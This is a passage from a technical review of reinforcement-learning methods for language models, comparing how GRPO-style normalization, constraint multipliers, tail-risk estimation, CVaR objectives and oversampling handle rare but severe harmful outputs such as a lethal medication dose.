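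They also rewrite the sum-first advantage in terms of the standardized values:

$$A=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}Z_R-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}Z_C.$$

The effective multiplier on harm is therefore $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$ instead of $\lambda$.

For a lone violation, this quantity has a ceiling. Suppose the lethal answer in the running group of eight reads well enough to earn an ordinary reward of 0.457, the mean of the other seven. Reward and cost are then uncorrelated within the group, so

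$$\frac{\lambda\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}=\frac{\lambda\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\lambda^2\sigma_C^2}},$$

which approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows. Here $\sigma_R$ is 0.149 and $\sigma_C$ is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.331. The lethal answer's standardized cost is $\sqrt{G-1}$, so its advantage approaches the familiar $-2.65$.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Effective multiplier, summed first | Lethal answer, summed first | Lethal answer, standardized separately | Gap between 0.7 and 0.2, summed first | Same gap, standardized separately |
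|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.57 | −0.26 | 3.28 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0.91 | −2.41 | −2.65 | 1.38 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −2.64 | −26.5 | 0.15 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | −2.65 | −2,646 | 0.0015 | 3.36 |

Under the sum-first method, raising $\lambda$ slightly above 10 lowers the weight on ordinary reward about 22 times as fast as it raises the weight on harm. Standardizing harm and ordinary reward separately restores the developer's control over the penalty and preserves the differences among the ordinary answers.

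The earlier derivation of the average update applies here with one extra factor. Under separate standardization, the effective penalty is $\lambda s\sqrt{G-1}$, or $0.42\lambda$ for the medication prompt, so an intended penalty of 1,000 would need a multiplier of about 2,400. The lethal answer's advantage would then be about −6,300, and its group would dominate the batch just as it does when the developer removes the standard deviation. Softmax weights keep the advantage small by cutting the weight on ordinary reward to about 0.0004. The ratio of the harm weight to the ordinary reward weight is the same, so the noise remains.

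Separate standardization also discards the size of a cost when every other answer in the group has a cost of zero. The developer has to express severity through the multipliers, with one rule for lethal answers and another for milder harm. Even then, if a group contained one answer of each kind and the lethal rule's multiplier were more than seven times the other rule's, training would reinforce the less harmful answer, leaving ordinary reward aside.

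### Lava, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. An agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery fall below 10 percent. Lava covered 20 percent of the tiles. The limit for each violation was 1 percent, and training used five random seeds and groups of eight.

The sum-first method drove both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Separate standardization was more stable across seeds, and it let the violation rates rise toward their limits where that helped the agent reach the goal. In a related test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava made the sum-first agent avoid it almost completely.

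Summing first need not weaken a penalty, because the effective multiplier approaches 1 even for a tiny $\lambda$ when the ordinary rewards barely vary. If all eight attempts miss the goal, their rewards differ only because of lava, and standardization gives it full weight for any positive $\lambda$. The same happens when a safety prompt gets seven perfect refusals and one harmful answer.

The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and groups of 16. The policy had to make progress and drive comfortably, with 99 percent compliance on each of three rules: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives scores out of 100 on 450 difficult real scenes.

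| Training | Collision-free | In drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, summed first | 89.1 | 62.5 | 96.8 | 44.5 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized separately | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Constrained PPO | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

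During training with the sum-first method, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance never reached 99 percent and progress kept improving. With separate standardization, compliance rose within about 1,000 steps while progress fell, which is the effect the multipliers were meant to have.

Separate standardization only slightly reduced collisions, the worst kind of failure, raising the collision-free rate from 95.3 to 95.7 percent, or about two scenes. On a second set of synthetic scenes that required the policy to recover from mistakes, the collision-free rate was 85.3 percent with separate standardization, 81.0 percent with the sum-first method, and 89.5 percent with constrained PPO. No method reached 99 percent on both rules in the table.

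The third experiment used grade-school mathematics. The policy earned its main reward for short solutions, and accuracy was a constraint. Two further constraints required a valid format and an integer answer 99 percent of the time.

| Model size | Required accuracy | Summed first | Standardized separately | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
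| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 120 tokens on average with the sum-first method and 257 with separate standardization, but the sum-first method's shorter responses were more often wrong. Girgis and colleagues report that the policies met the accuracy requirements on the training problems, but test results with separate standardization fell 4 to 10 points short of those requirements. A multiplier controls the violation rate on the training prompts, and the rate can be higher on other prompts.

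### Other evidence for separate standardization

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method based on a different argument. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only the order of the total rewards, so an answer that is better on one of two rewards and tied on the other gets the same advantage as an answer that is better on both. Standardizing each reward before adding them makes the advantage twice as large for the answer that is better on both. GDPO then divides the combined advantages by their standard deviation across the batch.

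That last division brings back the batch-wide ceiling on a lone lethal answer's advantage, however large its weight.

The experiments concern accuracy, format and length. Across five training runs on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation never learned the format. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME mathematics competition, GDPO scored 53.1 percent and GRPO 50.2 percent. Both scored below the original model's 55.4 percent because training also rewarded short answers.

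Even with separate standardization, changing a reward's weight did not reliably change the model's behavior. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, which raised GDPO's AIME score to 57.7 percent.

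A developer could apply the same condition to harm by giving ordinary reward only to harmless answers. Otherwise, a lethal answer can be rewarded for being well written. If the lethal answer in the running example had an ordinary reward of 0.7, separate standardization would reinforce it at any multiplier below about 0.48.

In the mathematics comparison by Girgis and colleagues, GDPO with fixed weights reached 62.9, 77.0 and 76.8 percent accuracy at the three model sizes, well below Constrained GRPO, so much of the benefit there came from the adjustable multipliers.

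*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the constrained method to a robot arm that must move objects without touching obstacles. The policy trains in groups of 16 attempts inside a model that predicts video of each attempt. A second network estimates the chance of contact, and the limit on the average predicted cost is 0.2. On the test closest to training, the robot finished the task without a collision in 53.25 percent of attempts, compared with 45.00 percent for the best earlier method. With obstacles in new positions, the margin was only 0.12 percentage points.

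The constraint itself contributed less than those totals suggest. In an ablation on one task, safe success was 48 percent with the adjustable multiplier and 46 percent with a fixed one. The reported percentages are consistent with 50 attempts per setting, which would make the difference a single attempt. The multiplier's starting value mattered far more because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. Safe success was 38 percent when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6.

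At the chosen checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. Yet in the main test, 64.5 percent of attempts succeeded and only 53.25 percent succeeded safely, so about one success in six involved a collision. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the limit on actual cost.

### Failures of separate channels and large penalties

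Separate standardization can also cancel useful signals. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives no learning signal. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but the two sets of standardized rewards are exact opposites, so they sum to zero unless the two rewards have different weights.

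*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) attributes four failed runs to a similar conflict. Verma trained a search agent on five reward components, including answer quality, support from sources and search cost, and standardized each one separately. (This method is also called GDPO but is a different design.) The first version failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory around step 213 without having learned, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Training succeeded with a single combined reward that counted good search behavior only if the answer was correct.

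Verma attributes the result to correlation between the reward components. An agent that searched thoroughly tended to find better support but also received a larger penalty, so the signals partly canceled. Harm and helpfulness can conflict in the same way when a more detailed answer is both more useful and more dangerous. The evidence is thin, however. Verma lists no best score for the first two runs, and a memory failure is a poor test of the method.

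As a compromise, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward in the numerator but replaces the standard deviation in the denominator with the square root of the sum of all correlations between reward components. Correlations don't depend on scale, so the size of a 1,000-point penalty no longer affects the denominator.

In the running group, ordinary reward and harm are uncorrelated, so the divisor is $\sqrt2$ and the lethal answer's advantage is about −619. In a clean group, the harm component doesn't vary, so it drops out and the divisor is 1. By the earlier calculation of the average update, the effective penalty would be about 71 percent of the intended one, again applied through rare, very large updates.

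On code generation with seven reward components, Hu and colleagues' method had the highest average score across four benchmarks at all four model sizes. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 51.5 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for GDPO and 47.3 percent for GRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other, so standardizing the components separately made almost no difference.

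A larger penalty can also reduce compliance. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a hybrid-vehicle controller trained to finish a 3,605-step trip with the battery charge within 0.2 percentage points of a target. The training method included the penalty in the return before standardizing, and added a separate ranking term afterward. Raising the penalty multiplier from 100 to 350 increased the share of successful trips late in training from 39.8 to 79.7 percent, but raising it to 1,000 reduced the share to 49.2 percent.

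They blame the decline on noisier gradients. Another possibility is that the worst misses dominate the standard deviation when the multiplier is very large, making a near miss look almost the same as a success. Both explanations are tentative because the sweep used only one random seed. Raising the cap on the weight of the separately added ranking term also made results worse.

The target in the main experiment was 99 percent success, but late in training success averaged 75.4 percent over four seeds. The ranking weight reached its cap by about update 200 in every run, and the penalty multiplier stayed near its cap for most of training. When a policy cannot meet its limit, the cap on the multiplier determines the penalty, so the developer is again choosing the penalty by hand.

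### Safety training with measured harm rates

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) is the most relevant study of harmful outputs. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests, using four answers per prompt and eight prompts per step for 80 steps. Han set separate limits that allowed harmful assistance in up to 10 percent of answers to harmful requests and refusals in up to 10 percent of answers to harmless ones. A separate language model then judged the trained policy's answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts. The figures are averages over three seeds.

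| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limit | 8.9% |
| Limits, summed first | 10.2% |
| Limits, standardized separately, uncorrected harm and refusal scores | 7.6% |
| Limits, standardized separately, corrected scores | 4.8% |
| Limits, group mean only, corrected scores | 6.1% |

The second row is direct evidence of the ceiling in safety training. The harm multiplier $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. On a harmful prompt, Han's ordinary reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer helps with the request. Subtracting the harm penalty $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and standardization cancels the factor $1+\lambda$ exactly.

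With separate standardization and corrected scores, harm was lower than under standard GRPO in every seed. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4.0 percent on a set of 100 requests, but stayed at or below 2 percent on a set of 400.

The correction was needed because the multiplier depends on the average score as well as on the ranking of answers. The scoring model's average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labeled rate was 0.02. This made the refusal limit look violated, so its multiplier rose and pushed the policy to refuse less often. Han proves that if the scorer's average is too high by $b$, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at $d-b$ instead of the limit $d$.

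After correction, the bias was about 0.01, which is small beside a 10 percent limit but 100 times a limit of one in 10,000. If the scorer overstated the harm rate by that much, the policy would seem to break the stricter limit even if it never caused harm. If the scorer understated it by the same amount, the multiplier would stay at zero until the true rate exceeded 1 percent.

Han deliberately chose training data in which harm was common. Of 598 candidate prompts, Han kept the 130 for which four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones, and trained on 120 of those prompts.

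*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which unsafe answers are common rather than rare. About half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. For Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO reduced harmful answers from 38.2 to 32.6 percent on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, but increased them from 8.3 to 32.0 percent on StrongREJECT, a similar test.

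Their method, Beacon, adds supervised training on safe reference answers, among other changes, and reduced the HarmBench figure to 3.2 percent. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, however, GRPO did slightly better, reducing harmful answers on HarmBench from 52.3 to 18.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent under Beacon. A reference answer provides a safe example when the policy never produces one itself, but a policy that recommends a lethal dose once in 10,000 attempts already writes safe answers nearly every time.

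None of these experiments tests harm that is both rare and severe.

### Rare harm and the multiplier

Separate standardization doesn't solve the problem of clean groups, where every standardized cost is zero and the multiplier has nothing to act on.

Rarity also makes the multiplier unreliable. At $q=0.0001$, a batch of 4,096 answers contains 0.4 violations on average. If the limit is also 0.0001, the policy exactly meets it, but two thirds of the batches would contain no violation, and the multiplier would fall. In a batch with one violation, the measured rate would be 0.00024, more than twice the limit, and the multiplier would rise. If the true rate doubled to 0.0002, it would take about 20 batches, or 80,000 answers, for the excess to reach twice its standard error, and the policy would have changed many times by then.

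The adjustments are also tiny. If one answer in 1,000 were lethal and the limit were one in 10,000, Han's adjustment speed of 0.5 would raise the multiplier by an average of 0.00045 per batch. The multiplier would take about 2,200 batches to reach 1, and more than five million to reach the 2,400 needed for an effective penalty of 1,000. A faster adjustment would increase the noise by the same factor.

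A looser limit is worse because it can remove the extra penalty while lethal answers continue. The limits in these experiments were mostly between 1 and 20 percent. A policy that gave a lethal answer in one of 10,000 attempts would satisfy all of them, so the multiplier would fall toward zero. The grid agents similarly let violations rise toward the permitted rate.

For a lethal dose, a fixed multiplier is therefore safer than one that adjusts to each batch. A developer who still wants it to adjust could sample extra answers only to measure the violation rate, without computing gradients for them. At $q=0.0001$, 100,000 answers would contain ten violations on average, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about a third of its value.

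## Estimating the tail and training against the worst cases

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes measure events that were bad but not catastrophic and extrapolate to worse ones, which takes less data than counting rare disasters. Researchers have tried this method on language models. Others train policies directly on their worst outcomes.

### Extreme value theory

Let severity be a number that is higher for worse outputs, such as the negative of the reward. Extreme value theory describes the largest severities in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes averages.

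The older approach, block maxima, divides the observations into equal blocks and keeps only the largest value from each, such as the highest river level of each year. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as the blocks grow, the limit must be a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

The other approach keeps every observation above a high threshold $u$ and studies the excesses, meaning the amounts by which these observations exceed $u$. Under broad conditions, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

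$$P(\text{excess}>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger ones become rare. 2.8 percent of excesses are larger than 10 when $\sigma=1$ and $\xi=0.5$. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and one excess in 22,000 is that large. With $\xi=-0.2$, no excess can be larger than 5.

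The usual theory assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that moderately severe outcomes follow the same pattern as extreme ones. The second assumption is doubtful for the medication prompt, because a misplaced decimal point turns a correct dose into a tenfold overdose without producing smaller overdoses first. Doses 20 and 50 percent too high would help predict how often the model recommends ten times too much if its errors were small misjudgments of the dose.

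### Why one group is too small

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of a fitted tail shape $\xi$ as approximately $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations above the threshold. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, a group of eight answers contains 0.4 such observations on average, too few to fit any curve. A batch of 2,048 answers contains about 100, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 when $\xi$ is near zero.

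Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail shapes takes about 1,570 observations above the threshold for each, or roughly 15 batches. Pooling 15 batches mixes answers from many prompts and from a policy that changed after every batch. The fitted tail describes that mixture and may not hold for any single prompt.

Zhou's pilot study shows that a fit to few observations can mislead. Zhou measured the toxicity of Qwen2.5-3B's completions with and without random noise added to the model's input. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 observations above the threshold, the noise seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916. Every pilot condition had passed a standard test of whether the curve fits the data.

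Even the larger fits depended on the scoring scale. The toxicity classifier returned probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and on that scale four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with shape parameters from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, the shape parameters fell to between −0.18 and 0. A developer who fits a tail to a judging model's 0-to-1 scores could have the same problem.

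### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Another option is to extrapolate over prompts instead of answers. A single answer is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer varies continuously from prompt to prompt, even among prompts that have never produced one.

These small probabilities are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

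Some of the increase could be scoring error. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests. The much lower Olmo figure suggests that the judge's error rate is no more than about one in 50,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the chance $p$ that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score,

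$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, for high scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},$$

where $a$ is negative.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 1 percent for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\log p$ shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 4.6 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000.

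The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude.

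Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from token probabilities without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such answers more than half the time.

A developer can use a forecast like this to judge that a model isn't ready for release, but can't compute a policy gradient from it. That calculation requires specific answers and a weight for each. The forecast is a single number about prompts nobody has tried, so it doesn't identify any answer to make less likely.

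In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained a model to reduce the forecast's error. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They could train on the forecast because it is a smooth function of the model's parameters when software calculates the elicitation probabilities exactly.

Their motivation was that the forecast can fail badly. For all eleven models they tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would open with an offensive word. A small test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, and a line fitted to the common kinds will not account for it.

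In the main language experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training with the new objective cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while simply minimizing the leak probabilities cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability by roughly 40 orders of magnitude, so the main benefit of the new objective was a more reliable forecast rather than a safer model.

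A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by discarding any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk.

The password is a single token, so one pass through the model gives its exact probability, but a lethal recommendation can take too many forms to list, so its probability has to be estimated from samples. Schwarzer and Niekum's method also worked with sampled scores, but only in a simple grid game.

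### CVaR and the worst 1 percent of eight answers

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) turns the tail into a training objective. $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average reward within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $t_\alpha$ is the reward at the edge of that fraction, then for continuous rewards

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb E[\,r\mid r\le t_\alpha\,].$$

Take the medication prompt with $q=0.0001$ and a reward of −1000 for lethal answers, and suppose each of the seven ordinary rewards is equally likely. The average reward is 0.36. The worst 1 percent of answers consists of the lethal ones, which make up a hundredth of it, and ordinary answers that earned 0.2. Its average is

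$$0.01\times(-1000)+0.99\times0.2=-9.8.$$

If the rate of lethal answers doubled, the average reward would fall by 0.1 and $\operatorname{CVaR}_{0.01}$ by 10. The CVaR objective gives each lethal answer $1/\alpha = 100$ times the weight it has in the average.

For $n$ sampled answers, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give a standard estimate of the gradient. When the answers come from the current policy, it is

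$$\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\,r_i\le t_\alpha}(r_i-t_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Training ignores answers above the threshold and discourages each answer below it in proportion to how far below it falls.

The threshold $t_\alpha$ is hard to estimate from a group of eight answers, because the worst 1 percent of the group is only $8\times0.01=0.08$ of an answer. Software that estimates the threshold from the group has to use one of the eight rewards, and for any $\alpha$ up to one eighth it uses the lowest. If the group contains one lethal answer, the threshold is therefore −1000. The lethal answer then gets a weight of $-1000-(-1000)=0$, and the other seven are excluded because they lie above the threshold, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

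With $\alpha=0.01$, the lowest answer gets a nonzero weight only if the group has more than 100 answers. A threshold learned from many earlier groups avoids this problem. With $t_\alpha=0.2$, the lethal answer gets its full penalty multiplied by 100. But catastrophic answers still appear in only 0.08 percent of groups of eight, and the updates they cause become even larger relative to the rest of training.

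### Three different tails

Three methods for language models estimate the threshold from more than one group, and each targets a different tail. They are RA-RLHF (Chaudhary and colleagues) and the methods in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it ranks | Worst fraction | Source of the threshold |
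|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Answers to different prompts | 20 to 40% in the settings compared | Ranking within a batch |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Answers to the same prompt | 10 to 90% | A network shared by all prompts |
| Ren and colleagues | Total scores on several mathematics problems | 20%, with some weight up to 80% | A running estimate across training steps |

RA-RLHF begins by training on every answer in the batch, then gradually discards the best ones until only the chosen worst fraction remains. The early phase lets the policy learn what a good answer looks like. Because the batch mixes prompts, the remaining answers will come largely from the most difficult prompts, and an unusually bad answer to an easy prompt may be discarded if it scores higher than they do.

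The evaluation also concerns difficult prompts, which GPT-2 had to continue in a positive tone for film reviews and without toxicity for online comments. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with RA-RLHF and −1.16 with ordinary training, but the results varied so much between the three random seeds that the difference is uncertain. On the most toxic comments, the average safety score rose more clearly, from 1.69 with ordinary training to 2.06 with RA-RLHF. These improvements in typical answers to hard prompts provide little evidence about one-in-ten-thousand answers to an ordinary prompt.

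Liu, Wu and colleagues define the tail that matters for the medication prompt, the worst answers to the same prompt. They use another formula for CVaR:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_t\left\{t-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,t-r)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $t$ is the threshold, so a small network can learn to predict it from the prompt and $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, each answer above the prediction raises it by one step and each answer below lowers it by nine, so the prediction settles where a tenth of the answers lie below it. With $\alpha=0.0001$, each answer below would lower it by 9,999 steps, which would make the estimate extremely noisy.

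They trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to avoid harmful answers. The table gives average safety scores, assigned by a learned model, for the worst 20 percent and the worst 80 percent of outcomes. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
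| One policy with an adjustable risk level | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on a narrower tail made the worst answers much safer without lowering the broader average. This is the best evidence for CVaR training in this setting, but the narrowest tail tested still covered 10% of answers, 1,000 times the frequency of a one-in-ten-thousand event.

Group normalization could also cancel the benefit. In the formula above, every answer above the threshold contributes the same value, $t$. If the software standardized these contributions within a group of eight, a lone answer below the threshold would get an advantage of −2.65 no matter how low its reward is.

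RiskPO targets problems that a model has not yet learned to solve. A right-or-wrong reward has no gradual tail, so Ren and colleagues combine answers to several problems into a bundle and add up the scores. They track the 20th percentile of the bundle scores by updating

$$t\leftarrow t+\gamma\,(0.2-\text{fraction of bundles scoring below }t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed, and they track the 80th percentile in the same way. Bundles below the 20th percentile get extra weight, and those above the 80th get none.

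A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.65 percent on six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.87 percent for DAPO and 40.41 percent for GRPO. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition test, RiskPO led DAPO by two problems. In a separate test on easier problems, bundles of five worked best, averaging 68.25 percent, compared with 65.80 percent without bundling.

The running threshold could help with rare harm because it draws on many training steps. Bundling would be harmful because all the answers in a bundle share one advantage, so if a lethal answer were bundled with four good answers to other prompts, training would discourage all five equally.

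### Fitting the tail during training

In finance, researchers have combined CVaR with a fitted generalized Pareto tail. Let $p_u$ be the fraction of losses above the threshold $u$. The estimated average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

Suppose 5 percent of losses exceed $u=10$, the scale is 2 and the shape is 0.2. The formula then gives an average of 27 for the worst 0.1 percent of losses. With a shape of 0.4, the average rises to 45. With 100 observations above the threshold, Zhou's formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 for a shape of 0.2, so the two cases would be barely distinguishable.

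Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used this estimate to train a neural network to hedge a stock option. The network chose how much stock to hold on each of 63 days, and the simulated price occasionally jumped. To compare the fitted tail with the ordinary CVaR estimate, they trained one policy with each to reduce the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses.

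| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all market conditions | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, all market conditions | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme conditions | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme conditions | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The gains appeared only in the second test, which used 3,000 simulations from the 0.1 percent of market outcomes with the largest option payoffs. In a separate comparison over four training runs, both policies were trained to reduce the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses. Training with the fitted tail reduced this average faster at first, but the two methods were about equal after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against interpreting the gains in extreme conditions as an equal reduction in overall risk.

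This method needs many samples and a loss that changes smoothly with the network's parameters, and language model training lacks both. The method's smallest training set had 50,000 simulations, so its worst 0.1 percent contained 50 losses, whereas the worst 0.1 percent of a group of eight answers is 0.008 of an answer. Because the hedging loss is smooth, the software can differentiate the fitted tail directly. A judge's score for a sampled answer doesn't change smoothly with the parameters, so a language model version would need a different gradient estimator.

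### Sampling dangerous cases more often

The shortage of catastrophic outputs is easier to fix by changing what the software samples. A developer can choose dangerous prompts more often than they normally occur, and then reduce the weight of each one to compensate. If prompt $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in the normal mix and $Q(x)$ in the altered one, its importance weight is $P(x)/Q(x)$. Writing $g(x)$ for a prompt's expected gradient,

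$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,g(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,g(x),$$

so the average update is the same as with normal sampling.

The same method works for answers. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make it more willing to cause harm, then sample answers from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005, the estimated harm rate of the original model is $100\times0.0005/500$, or one in 10,000. These estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

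*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling tended to beat extrapolation at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small models. It also notes that using importance sampling to reduce such outputs "essentially recovers standard adversarial training", in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

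In the earlier run of 500 batches, each batch has 128 prompts with 16 answers each, and one of those prompts is a medication prompt. If the developer makes half of the prompts medication prompts and keeps $q$ at 0.0001 and the penalty at 1,000, the policy writes 512,000 answers to them instead of 8,000. The expected number of lethal answers rises from 0.8 to 51.2, and the chance of seeing none falls from 45 percent to practically zero.

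To compensate, each medication prompt gets a weight of $(1/128)/(1/2)=1/64$. Each other prompt gets a weight of 1.98, because there are about half as many of them as before. The table shows the total push against lethal answers over the run, before averaging over the batch.

| Procedure | Expected lethal answers | Push against each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean only, normal sampling | 0.8 | −937.5 | −750 |
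| Group mean only, oversampling with weights | 51.2 | −14.6 | −750 |
| GRPO, normal sampling | 0.8 | −3.87 | −3.1 |
| GRPO, oversampling, weights applied to rewards | 51.2 | −3.87 | −198 |
| GRPO, oversampling, weights applied to advantages | 51.2 | −0.06 | −3.1 |

The total push is the same in the first two rows, but oversampling divides it into 64 times as many pieces. This cuts the variance of the push by a factor of 64 but roughly doubles the variance of the updates from other prompts.

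The fourth row shows how GRPO can undo the correction. All 16 answers in a group have the same weight, so standardization cancels the weight, and medication prompts count 64 times as much as intended. Applying the weight after standardization, as in the last row, restores the average GRPO update but not the information about severity that GRPO removed.

Weights on individual answers can fail in a similar way when they are applied before standardization. Suppose an altered model produces a lethal answer one time in eight, so a lethal answer's weight is 0.0008 and an ordinary answer's is 1.14. Multiplying the rewards in the running example's group by these weights turns −1000 into −0.8, but standardization then gives the lethal answer an advantage of −2.47, almost the same as the −2.65 it would get without weights. Multiplying that −2.65 by the weight after standardization would give −0.002.

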